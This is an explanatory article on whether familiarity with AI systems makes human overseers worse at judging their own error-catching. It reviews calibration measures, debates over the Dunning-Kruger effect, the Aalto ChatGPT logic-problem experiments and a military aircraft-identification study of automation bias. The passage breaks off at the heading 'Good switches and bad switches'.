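# Does familiarity with AI systems make human overseers worse judges of their own oversight?

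## What overseers, familiarity and calibration mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and measures its success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. An overseer is someone who judges an AI system's output or conduct and can accept, reject or correct it. Examples include radiologists who read scans that an AI tool has already marked up and programmers who review code that an AI agent wrote.

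Overseers also have to judge how well they catch errors. A radiologist who misses a third of the tool's errors can ask a colleague for a second reading if she knows she misses that many. If she believes she misses almost none, she will not ask, and the hospital will go on treating her signature as a safeguard.

Psychologists have found reasons to doubt that familiarity with AI makes people better at this kind of self-judgement, and a few reasons to believe it does. Most people would probably guess that it does, because someone who has used a system for years, or who knows how engineers build one, ought to know where it fails.

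### Who the overseers are

AI developers rely on several kinds of overseer. Raters score a model's answers or pick the better of two, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. If raters reward a well-written wrong answer without noticing the error, training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Red-teamers try to make a system misbehave before its release, for instance by coaxing it into giving dangerous instructions. An overconfident red-teamer who finds no problems concludes that the system has none. Monitors read the logs of a system in use or approve its actions, and they can block an action or raise an alarm. Most of what they look at is harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert.

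All of these jobs get harder when the AI does work that the overseer could not have done. Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not reliably judge unaided. Many of these methods give the overseer help from AI. For example, one model might criticise another's answer, or two models might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. The overseer can then misjudge the help as well as the answer.

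Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of oversight. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, reliably enough that human and AI together do better than either would alone. Synergy seems hard to achieve without self-knowledge, because the overseer must have a fair idea of who is usually wrong when they and the system disagree.

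### Three kinds of familiarity

People can be familiar with AI in different ways. AI knowledge is an understanding of how AI systems work, for example that a language model generates text by prediction and can produce a reference to an article that doesn't exist. Tool experience is how long or how often a person has used AI systems. Domain skill is ability in the task itself, such as programming or reading X-rays, apart from any knowledge of AI.

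Skill at a task, understanding of AI and experience using AI are different things, but studies often mix them. A senior radiologist may have first used an AI tool last week, the engineer who built the tool may be unable to read an X-ray, and a student may have used a chatbot every day for three years without knowing how it works. A questionnaire on "AI literacy" can combine how well people understand AI and how often they use it into a single score. A study of "experienced" programmers can select for skill, for years on one project or for months with a coding assistant.

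It also matters whether researchers test people's knowledge or ask people to rate it themselves. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), the psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how familiar they were with various financial concepts, some of which did not exist. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more of the invented concepts they claimed to know, regardless of their actual knowledge. Psychologists call this overclaiming. Warning people that some items were fictitious did not weaken the link, so showing off is an unlikely explanation. In the last experiment, the researchers made people feel more knowledgeable about geography, and those people then reported familiarity with places that do not exist.

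Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, pooled 17 of their studies and found that people with more actual knowledge of a topic, by contrast, overclaimed less about it. The effect was modest, and it was strongest among people who considered themselves experts. Two studies of "AI knowledge" could therefore reach opposite results just because one measured knowledge with a test and the other used self-ratings.

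### Verdicts, scores and catch rates

Overseers can misjudge the accuracy of a single verdict, their overall score, or their catch rate, which is the share of faulty AI outputs they detect. Suppose an AI agent hands a reviewer 100 pieces of code, 10 of them faulty, and the reviewer approves all 100. He is right 90 times. If he guesses afterwards that he got about 90 right, his estimate of his overall score is accurate, even though his catch rate is zero.

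People who say they are usually right about a tool normally mean their score. Safety depends far more on their catch rate, which they learn little about from experience. Many errors in AI output are silent faults, which no failed test or warning reveals, and a reviewer who lets one through rarely finds out.

Overestimation is a person's estimate of their own score minus their actual score. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. When well-calibrated overseers say they are 80 percent sure, they are right about 80 percent of the time. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right judgments from their wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right judgment got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means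 perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Take two overseers, Ana and Ben, who each get 14 of 20 verdicts right. Ana is 90 percent sure every time. Her confidence implies 18 right verdicts, so if she estimates her score that way she overestimates it by 4. Her AUC is 0.5, because all her verdicts tie. Ben says 90 percent for ten of his verdicts and 50 percent for the other ten, which averages 70 percent. Nine of the verdicts he was sure of are right, and five of the doubtful ones. His calibration is perfect. To get his AUC, pair each of his 14 right verdicts with each of his 6 wrong ones, which makes 84 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 45 pairs, the two tie in 34, and the wrong verdict has the higher confidence in 5:

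AUC = (45 + 34/2) / 84 ≈ 0.74

The difference matters when they pass verdicts to a second reviewer. If Ben passes on the ten he doubts, the reviewer will see five of his six mistakes. Ana would have to pick ten of hers at random, and she can expect to include three mistakes.

Calibration can also change while sensitivity stays the same. If Ana lowered her confidence to 70 percent on every verdict, she would stop overestimating her score but still have no idea which verdicts to recheck. If Ben raised his confidence ratings from 90 and 50 percent to 99 and 81 percent, his average would rise to 90 percent, as inflated as Ana's is now. His AUC would stay at 0.74, because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings.

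Real experts look a little like a mixture of the two. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident in general and surer of their correct answers, but when they were wrong, they were at least as sure as the non-experts. Both groups also did poorly on Murphy's resolution, a measure of how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. An overseer like this deserves more trust on average, but their confidence gives no more warning of their errors than a novice's would.

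### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known better. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Overrating one's own judgment can plausibly lead to algorithm aversion, and overrating one's vigilance can plausibly lead to automation bias. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues more generally that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance on AI.

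Evidence that experience doesn't eliminate automation bias predates chatbots. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of people working with automated systems and decision aids. They found complacency, meaning reduced attention to the automated task, when people had manual tasks to do at the same time. Complacency occurred in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also occurred in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals. It led people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) and to fail to act when the system gave no alert (errors of omission).

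Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from a Georgetown University think tank, covers Tesla's Autopilot, incidents at Boeing and Airbus, and air defence in the US Army and Navy. Kahn and colleagues agree that the bias can lead knowledgeable users into even obvious errors, but they think leaders can reduce it through training, design and better processes.

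The review shows that experts are affected too, which is evidence that experience does not protect people, but it does not show that experts are affected more or that experience harms them. This literature also concerns what people do, and only indirectly what they believe about themselves. For example, an operator who has stopped checking an instrument may know that she has stopped.

### How familiarity might hurt

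One possible mechanism is that repeated success builds trust. Suppose a system makes one error in 200 outputs. An overseer who checks every output carefully will find nothing for long stretches, and so will one who only skims. If the skimmer misses the one error and nobody reports it, neither overseer knows of an error they missed. The skimmer then grows more confident each month without getting better at finding errors.

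People can also become overconfident after only a little experience. In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning had people learn to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. The learners did not start out overconfident, but after just a few cases they eagerly formed error-filled theories, and their confidence quickly rose above their accuracy. The researchers call this surge the beginner's bubble. Later cases exposed flaws in the theories, and confidence levelled off for a time while accuracy slowly caught up, then began to climb again. Surveys of financial literacy showed a similar pattern over the life course: self-ratings surged among young adults, while actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily. Overseers who don't find out about their mistakes see few cases that contradict their theories, so they may stay overconfident for much longer than these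 learners did.

Formal teaching can have a similar effect. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning found that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed to know more bogus finance terms than students in a comparison class. They found the same effect for a class in psychology and law, and it was still present two years later. Because students choose their classes, the researchers also ran experiments that randomly assigned people to a short training on GPS or another topic. The GPS group claimed more knowledge of bogus GPS terms and was more confident about real material the training hadn't covered, even after the researchers controlled for test scores. Part of the explanation is that a little schooling gives people a framework that almost any plausible term will fit. A short course on AI is also introductory education, so someone who has just learned what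 a "context window" is may feel able to explain a failure unrelated to context windows.

Fluent AI output may also make overseers overconfident. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), on students who learn with large language models (LLMs), draws on earlier findings by Koriat and Bjork that people become strongly overconfident when material feels fluent. It argues that students mistake a smooth explanation for understanding, and that they give high ratings to the features of AI tutors that spare them useful effort. Extending this from students to overseers is conjecture. Heavy users read more polished AI text, so they have more chances to be misled by it, but also more chances to learn that polish doesn't indicate accuracy.

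The last candidate is loss of practice. When an AI system takes over a task, the person who used to do it does it less, and may lose some of the skill needed to check the result without rating their own ability any lower. A doctor who was very good at spotting a certain lesion five years ago may still think she is that good.

### How familiarity might help

Familiarity can teach people what AI failures look like. A programmer who has seen a coding assistant call a nonexistent function will watch for it to happen again, and someone who knows that language models invent references will check them. This knowledge directly helps people catch a larger share of errors. It may also help them judge their own oversight, because people who know the typical failures also know which ones they are bad at spotting.

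Domain skill has the strongest evidence of helping, since Atir and colleagues found that true expertise gave some protection and Han and Dunning found less overall overconfidence among experts. The effect of tool experience probably depends a lot on whether people find out about errors. A translator whose clients complain about mistakes learns something from each year of use, but a rater who never hears which ratings were wrong may learn very little. Dunning co-wrote all of these studies of experts, beginners and overclaiming, so they are best treated as evidence from one research programme.

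### The Dunning-Kruger effect and its critics

The best-known claim about skill and self-judgement is the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logical reasoning and English grammar and asked them how well they had done. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) recount in *Skill and self-knowledge* that the bottom quarter in logical reasoning performed at around the 12th percentile and on average placed themselves at the 68th. The top quarter underestimated their standing, though by less. Kruger and Dunning explained this by a "dual burden", in which people who lack a skill do badly and also lack the knowledge to see that they did. For example, judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes the same knowledge as writing one. Kruger and Dunning also reported that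 training people in the skill greatly reduced the misjudgement.

If that account is right, the overseers to worry about are the weak ones, and skill brings self-knowledge with it. Critics reply that much of the pattern is arithmetic. Write a person's score as S = T + L, where T is true skill and L is luck on the day, and write E for the person's own estimate. Then

overestimation = E − S = E − T − L

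When researchers sort people by S, a disproportionate number of unlucky people, with negative L, end up in the bottom group. Their bad luck lowers S and so increases their measured overestimation. Good luck does the opposite in the top group. This is regression to the mean, and the best remedy is to rank people on one set of questions and compute their overestimation on another. The effect gets weaker when researchers control for regression to the mean.

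Some of the pattern can remain after that remedy even if people don't differ in insight. Suppose everyone finds it hard to estimate their own rank and guesses a little above average, say the 65th percentile. A person at the 12th percentile then overestimates their rank by 53 points and a person at the 90th underestimates theirs by 25, though both have the same insight into their own ability.

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that scores have a floor and a ceiling. A student who usually gets 95 out of 100 has much more room to predict too low than too high. Their data came from 665 Moscow students who predicted their grade halfway through a statistics exam and earned a bonus point for coming within 3 points of it. The students were slightly pessimistic on average, predicting 38.6 and scoring 39.8. A model in which each prediction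 is the true grade plus random error, with limits at both ends, reproduced the Dunning-Kruger curve almost perfectly. This shows that the curve can arise without any psychological difference between strong and weak students, but it doesn't rule out such a difference.

A direct test needs a confidence rating for every answer, which McIntosh and colleagues collected. Their 151 participants, students and graduates, solved 48 visual puzzles that established their skill level, then solved 90 more and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers computed d′, which measures how well a person tells the right solution from the wrong one. They measured sensitivity with meta-d′, which is the d′ one would infer from the confidence ratings alone if the person had perfect insight. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives efficiency, the share of what people knew about the puzzles that their confidence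 reflected. Poor performers had lower sensitivity, but their efficiency was no worse than anyone else's, and they were appropriately less confident on average than good performers. The Dunning-Kruger pattern in the data came overwhelmingly from the scores themselves.

A less skilled overseer's confidence is therefore a poorer guide to which verdicts need a second look, even if the overseer's self-knowledge is sound. This means that differences in AUC between skilled and unskilled overseers can reflect skill as well as self-knowledge.

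Chris Dawson and David de Meza go further than the other critics. They reanalysed data from thousands of people with a method that allows for chance in both the scores and the predictions, and found that the most able people were the most overconfident, according to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*. They suggest that overconfidence can come from trying to signal hidden ability, which able people have the most reason to do.

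The Dunning-Kruger effect still has defenders. A reply to the critics in The Psychologist lists groups in which researchers have found it, including medical residents, gun owners and tournament chess players. It also cites a 2021 study in which the people worst at telling fake news from real were the most willing to spread it. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, analyzed 18 ability tests that members of a British birth cohort took at ages 5, 10 and 16. They found that self-assessment tracked measured ability more closely among the more able. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, faults a well-known 2020 critique for converting people's ratings of their own intelligence to a linear IQ scale, when a normal curve would probably have been more suitable.

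The critics have the stronger case about the cause, because the experiment with puzzle-by-puzzle confidence ratings tested the dual burden directly and found no sign that it produces the pattern. Neither side disputes that people's confidence can differ from their performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which examines how far the Dunning-Kruger idea fits the use of AI, bases its argument on that narrower point and adds that the gap is most likely where independent feedback is weak. Reviewers of silent faults work in those conditions. Knowledge of AI is separate from task skill, and researchers have since tested whether it widens or narrows the gap among people solving logic problems with ChatGPT.

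## AI knowledge and self-assessment on logic problems solved with ChatGPT

Two experiments led by Aalto University in Finland provide the most direct evidence that people who think they understand AI overrate their work with it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic problems with ChatGPT and then guess how many they had got right. They reported the results in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, published in its final version in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026.

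### Scores and self-estimates

In Study 1, 246 people worked through 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had to prompt ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once before answering, and they rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On average, they solved 12.98 problems but believed they had solved 16.50.

ChatGPT clearly helped the participants. In an earlier study by other researchers, 3,543 people averaged 9.45 on the same problems without it. But the participants added nothing, on average, to what ChatGPT could do alone, since it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Fernandes and colleagues see a hint of synergy in the 55 percent of participants who beat that average. The hint is weak, because someone who copied all of ChatGPT's answers would also beat its average about half the time, by luck.

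When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59 percent of participants described relying on it heavily, often pasting in the question and taking the answer. Participants sent 11,944 prompts in all, but only 3,074 remained after the researchers removed text copied from the problems, so each participant averaged less than one prompt per problem in their own words.

People in Study 1 may have had no reason to estimate their scores carefully, so in Study 2 the researchers promised a small bonus for accurate estimates. They also added a group who worked without AI. They analysed data from 245 people who used ChatGPT and 207 who did not.

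| Group | Problems solved (of 20) | Believed solved | Overestimation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 | 0.62 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

Both groups in Study 2 overestimated their scores by nearly the same amount, because ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 problems and estimates by 3.5. It also hardly changed sensitivity. An AUC of 0.62 is only slightly better than guessing. In Study 1, people were on average 82 percent sure of their right answers and 77 percent sure of their wrong ones. For 36 of the 246, confidence did not help at all in telling which answers were right.

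### Misjudging the tool

Before they started, the participants in Study 1 predicted that they would solve 15.96 problems on average with ChatGPT's help, so most of their overestimation was already present. After they had worked through twenty problems without feedback, their estimates were half a point higher.

The researchers also asked participants how many problems ChatGPT would have solved alone. After the task, the average answer was 17.74, about four more than it actually solved. A few people must have entered numbers above 20, because the spread of answers is too wide for a 20-point scale. But two of the four performance groups did not have this problem, and their averages were 17.7 and 18.0.

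So a large part of the apparent overconfidence may be a mistaken belief about GPT-4o's accuracy. Someone who copies an answer from a tool they think is 90 percent accurate will expect to be right 90 percent of the time, whatever they think of their own reasoning. An overseer with this mistaken belief needs to know the tool's error rate, but one who overrates their own checking could know that rate exactly and still believe they catch most of the errors.

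### The link with self-rated AI knowledge

Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL), a questionnaire in which people rate their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. The table gives the correlations for people who used ChatGPT, with Study 1 before the slash and Study 2 after it. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

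| Self-rated scale | Overestimation | Problems solved | Average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21* / 0.20* | −0.06 / −0.04 | 0.13* / 0.21* | −0.10 / −0.21* |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 / 0.14* | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.25* / 0.14* | 0.03 / −0.12 |
| Practical application | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.24* / 0.22* | 0.05 / −0.15* |

People who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more in both studies, but did not solve more problems. The effect is small. With a correlation of 0.21, differences in self-rated technical understanding account for about 4 percent (0.21 squared) of the variance in overestimation. In Study 1, someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated understanding would overestimate by about 4.3 problems instead of 3.5. In samples of this size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09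 to 0.33. The researchers advise caution because the correlations are small.

Overestimation is a difference score, and *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), an analysis of Canadian adults' skills, avoids such scores because they correlate mechanically with the test result. This mechanical correlation is regression to the mean again, and it probably explains much of the strong negative correlation (−0.43 in Study 1) between overestimation and problems solved. It can't explain the link between overestimation and technical understanding, because technical understanding was almost unrelated to problems solved but correlated with the estimates, at 0.17 and 0.18.

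Self-reported technical understanding correlated with AUC at −0.10 in Study 1, which was not significant, and at −0.21 in Study 2, which was. In samples of about 245, these could both be noisy estimates of a single value near −0.15. If that value is real, it matters more for oversight than the inflated estimates do, because people who claimed more technical understanding would be worse at telling which of their answers to recheck.

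### Bias, noise and the missing Dunning-Kruger effect

The researchers also report that using AI cancels the Dunning-Kruger effect. They base this on a statistical model that separates two ways in which self-estimates can go wrong. Bias raises everyone's estimate. Noise means that people lack information about their own skill, so their estimates bunch towards the middle of the scale, and weak performers overestimate while strong ones underestimate. In the model, a person's expected estimate of their score is

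estimate = 20 × Φ((θ + b) / σ)

where θ is the person's real skill at the task, b is bias and σ is noise. Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a proportion, so that 0 becomes 50 percent and 1 becomes 84 percent. The person's expected true score is 20 × Φ(θ). If b is 0 and σ is 1, the two match. The researchers count a pattern as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

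In Study 1, σ was 1.01 with ChatGPT and 1.78 in the earlier sample, which worked without AI. In Study 2, it was 1.13 with ChatGPT and 1.53 without. Bias was positive in every group. The researchers conclude that people using ChatGPT overestimated themselves at every skill level, and that the weakest did not misjudge themselves more than the rest.

With the Study 2 values, the model predicts that someone who can solve 10 of the 20 problems would believe they had solved 13.8 without AI and 14.2 with ChatGPT. Someone who can solve 16 would believe they had solved 17.0 without AI and 18.1 with ChatGPT. Overestimation therefore falls from 3.8 problems for the weaker person to 1.0 for the stronger one without AI, and from 4.2 to 2.1 with ChatGPT. Weaker performers still overestimate more in the ChatGPT group, partly because nobody can believe they solved more than 20. The raw data from Study 1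 show the same pattern, with the lowest-scoring group overestimating by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7.

"Flattened" therefore describes the result better than "cancelled". In Study 2 the plausible ranges for σ overlapped, running from 0.93 to 1.36 with ChatGPT and from 1.18 to 1.96 without. Scores also varied less with ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of 2.4 compared with 3.6 without AI, which left smaller differences in skill for self-estimates to track. If everyone had copied answers from a model that is right two times in three, luck alone could have produced a spread of up to about 2.1. Many of the lowest scorers may just have received worse answers. Fernandes and colleagues allow for something like this when they write that AI may have made participants equally skilled but still unaware of how they were doing.

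Christopher Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* takes these results as the main evidence against the popular idea that AI pushes people further up a Dunning-Kruger curve. Koch instead proposes "metacognitive decoupling", in which AI improves people's output much faster than their understanding. Because people judge themselves by their output, their self-estimates rise while their calibration stagnates or gets worse. On this account, people with expertise in the task should be less affected.

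This explains why estimates rise along with scores. Koch also says the gap between the two widens, but the evidence for that is weak. It comes from comparing Study 1 with the older sample, where bias was about half as large. When Fernandes and colleagues recruited both groups themselves and offered both the same bonus, the gap was no wider with ChatGPT than without it.

### Does AI literacy bring overconfidence?

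Most people know the study through its publicity. Robin Welsch, the professor on the project, said in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Live Science's *The more that people use AI* went further and reported that the most experienced AI users trusted the answers most.

The Live Science version misstates what the researchers measured. SNAIL records how people rate their own AI literacy, not how much they use AI. The scale closest to use is practical application, and its correlations with overestimation were 0.05 and 0.09, neither significant.

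Welsch's wording is closer, but "brings" implies a cause, and the researchers did not teach people about AI and measure the effect. They also relied on self-ratings, which they list among the study's limitations. Some people rate themselves highly whatever the question, and they would report both a good understanding of AI and a good score on the logic problems. The two answers would then correlate even if knowledge of AI had no effect.

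Some of the data fit this explanation. In Study 2, all three scales correlated about equally with the score people believed they had got (0.18, 0.21 and 0.19), as a general habit of rating oneself highly would produce. Technical understanding stands out in the overestimation column partly because people who rated themselves highly on the other two scales also solved slightly more problems, which reduced their overestimation.

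The researchers could have settled much of this by giving SNAIL to the group without AI, but they didn't. If people in that group who claimed to understand AI also overestimated their scores, the link would have little to do with using ChatGPT; otherwise, something about working with ChatGPT would be causing it. People who rate their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimate their work with ChatGPT slightly more, but we can't tell why from the data.

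The task also differs from oversight. Participants were trying to solve problems and could use ChatGPT however they liked, whereas an overseer receives finished work and must find what is wrong with it. Participants did have to decide whether to accept ChatGPT's answers, but a total score doesn't measure how well they decided. For example, if ChatGPT gets 14 of 20 problems right, a person who copies every answer scores 14 and catches none of the six errors. A person who corrects three of the errors but changes three right answers to wrong ones also scores 14, despite catching half the errors.

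### Self-rated and tested knowledge

The study's findings apply to AI knowledge only to the extent that self-ratings track it, and they seem to track it poorly. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies in which participants rated their own AI literacy and also took a test. In these samples, the self-ratings barely predicted test scores. The correlations in the three studies were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05, and the pooled estimate was 0.055, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.16.

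The pooled figure is less reliable than one would expect from 2,765 participants. All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of one questionnaire, which is not SNAIL. The largest study, which has 77 percent of the weight, reports a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other. Still, the tests seem to measure something real. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced one of them, AICOS. According to Verí, AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test and at 0.04 with self-ratings.

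*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between self-ratings and test scores among 288 teachers in Taiwan. For a typical self-rating item, the teachers rated whether they could tell AI devices from other devices. One test question required them to choose which of four classroom tasks called for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. Correlations between the four kinds of self-rating and three kinds of test score ranged from 0.07 to 0.24.

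The researchers also sorted the teachers into groups with similar profiles. Among the 186 who had already studied AI literacy, 75 fell into a group that mildly overestimated their knowledge. The researchers report no such group among the 102 who had not. That would fit the earlier finding that an introductory finance class made students claim knowledge of invented terms. But a third of the untrained teachers also rated themselves about average and scored slightly below it. In their discussion, the researchers also describe overestimation as milder among the trained teachers than the untrained, which contradicts their results. The comparison is therefore weak evidence. It also covers only what teachers believe about their knowledge of AI, because nobody checked how well they judged their work with it.

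Tested knowledge of AI may predict quite different outcomes from self-rated knowledge. Verí describes a study of 83 people who took a test of generative AI knowledge and also rated their own ChatGPT literacy. Their test scores predicted how well they did on tasks with AI help, but their self-ratings did not. In a survey of 800 Israeli adults, those who scored higher on questions about how AI knowledge is produced and how AI affects society trusted generative AI less. This is the opposite of what one would expect if real knowledge of AI made people complacent, though lower trust doesn't guarantee better self-assessment.

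Some self-ratings do predict behaviour. In one questionnaire in Verí's review, people report whether they verify AI output and reflect on it. Those who scored higher judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant. People may report their habits more accurately than they rate their own knowledge.

The obvious next study would repeat the logic problems, add a test of AI knowledge alongside SNAIL, and include a group that works without AI. Nobody seems to have published such a study yet.

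### Other studies of self-assessment with AI

Study 2 replicated Study 1, but the same team ran both, and no other team appears to have repeated the experiment directly. Researchers rarely compare people's judgements of their own performance with their actual accuracy. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* (2026) reviewed 60 studies and found only one that did so, and that study did not involve generative AI.

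Experiments on other tasks also find that people are overconfident when they work with AI and, though this is less publicised, when they work without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models did better than those without, but both groups were substantially overconfident. When participants said they were more than 40 percent sure, those with a language model scored higher than those without. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026), students grew more confident after consulting ChatGPT, even though some of its advice was wrong, and they accepted a good deal of that wrong advice.

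Studies of learning are more mixed. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT. They did better during practice than students without AI but worse on a later exam without AI, and did not recognise the decline. However, *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* (Ballotti, 2026), a thesis on AI-assisted learning, did not find the overconfidence that earlier studies had reported.

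Learners also have to make a different judgement, about what they will be able to do without the tool. Fernandes and colleagues asked about work done with ChatGPT, so participants had to estimate the tool's accuracy as well as their own. Overseers are in much the same position as those participants, because they judge a result that depends on the machine.

### What happens as the models improve

GPT-4o solved 68 percent of these problems. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on problems like these, which alone could make the overestimation disappear, even if users learned nothing about themselves or the tool. For example, someone who copies every answer and believes they solved 17 of the 20 would overestimate by 3 with GPT-4o, which solves about 14, but underestimate by 2 with a model that solves 19.

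*Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* (2026) makes the general point that a system can improve the final product without improving the user's understanding or monitoring as much. A replication with a current model might therefore find well-calibrated participants, but this would not show that people had become better judges of their own work.

Sensitivity would be better to measure, but good models also make that harder because they leave people with few wrong answers. Someone with 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones provides 91 right-wrong pairs for calculating an AUC, while someone with one wrong answer in 20 provides only 19, all of which depend on how confident that person happened to feel about a single problem.

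## The public and military cadets identifying aircraft with AI advice

Identifying aircraft is closer to an overseer's job than solving the logic problems was. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and gave them advice they could accept or reject. People with a little background in AI changed their answers on an AI's advice more often than people with none, and the effect levelled off among those with the most background. If overseers behave the same way, a little knowledge of AI is riskier than none or a lot, and people who have just taken a short course need the closest supervision.

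People have died both when military operators trusted automated aircraft identification too much and when they trusted it too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Errors in the Patriot missiles' automated tracking and identification systems and the operators' practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to both. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

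### The task

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had three features to go by: the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and found out after each one whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, which went like this:

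1. The participant had 7 or 10 seconds to call an aircraft friendly or hostile, with some of its features partly or wholly hidden.
2. A supposed team member, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", offered an identification. The text described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for such conditions or as still in testing and training.
3. The participant saw their own first answer again and either kept it or changed it.

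In about one in nine rounds, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. The first five rounds were easier than the last five. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so participants could not always check the advice against the picture.

The researchers randomized who gave the advice, how well tested the adviser was said to be, and whether the advice was right. The AI described as "extensively tested" was therefore wrong about as often as the AI described as still in testing, but participants had no way of knowing this.

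### How the researchers measured AI background

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1 by combining three parts. Familiarity made up two fifths of the score and measured exposure to the topic, from never having heard of AI to working in AI research. Experience made up another two fifths and covered programming, use of everyday applications such as translation apps and search engines, and whether people realised that these applications use AI.

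Knowledge made up the last fifth, which the researchers tested with two quiz questions. One asked for the types of AI, and the right answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. The researchers gave knowledge the smallest weight because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both questions fully right.

The score therefore mixes AI knowledge with tool experience and exposure to the news, and most of it comes from self-reports. A programmer who ignores AI news could get the same score as someone who follows it closely but can't program. None of the questions covered whether people had ever checked an AI system's work for mistakes, which is the kind of familiarity most likely to help an overseer.

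### The size of the curve

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that the effect of background in AI would follow a curve. Based on research on beginners' overconfidence, they expected people with a little background to think they understood AI without knowing its limits. The table gives their statistical model's predictions of how often people would change their answer after advice from the AI, with other traits held at their averages.

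| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The effect is modest. Given 100 pieces of AI advice, the most easily swayed people would change about five more answers than people with no background.

It is also hard to say who the most easily swayed people are. In the model, the log-odds of changing an answer depend on background B through the terms

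1.289 B − 1.547 B²

which are largest at B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42. The average respondent scored 0.23, and three quarters scored below about 0.31. For most people, then, the model predicts more switching as background increases. The predicted rate is already about 24 percent for the average respondent, and it falls below that only for people who score above 0.60, about two and a half standard deviations above the average.

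The drop to 16 percent is partly an extrapolation. The model gives that figure for a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86, where it gives about 19 percent, nearly the same as for people with no background.

In the raw averages, switching was instead most common near the average score, then fell and levelled out above about 0.31. That puts the peak at the typical member of the public, rather than at someone with considerably more background than most. In both versions, people with no background changed their answers less often than people with some.

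### Good switches and bad switches

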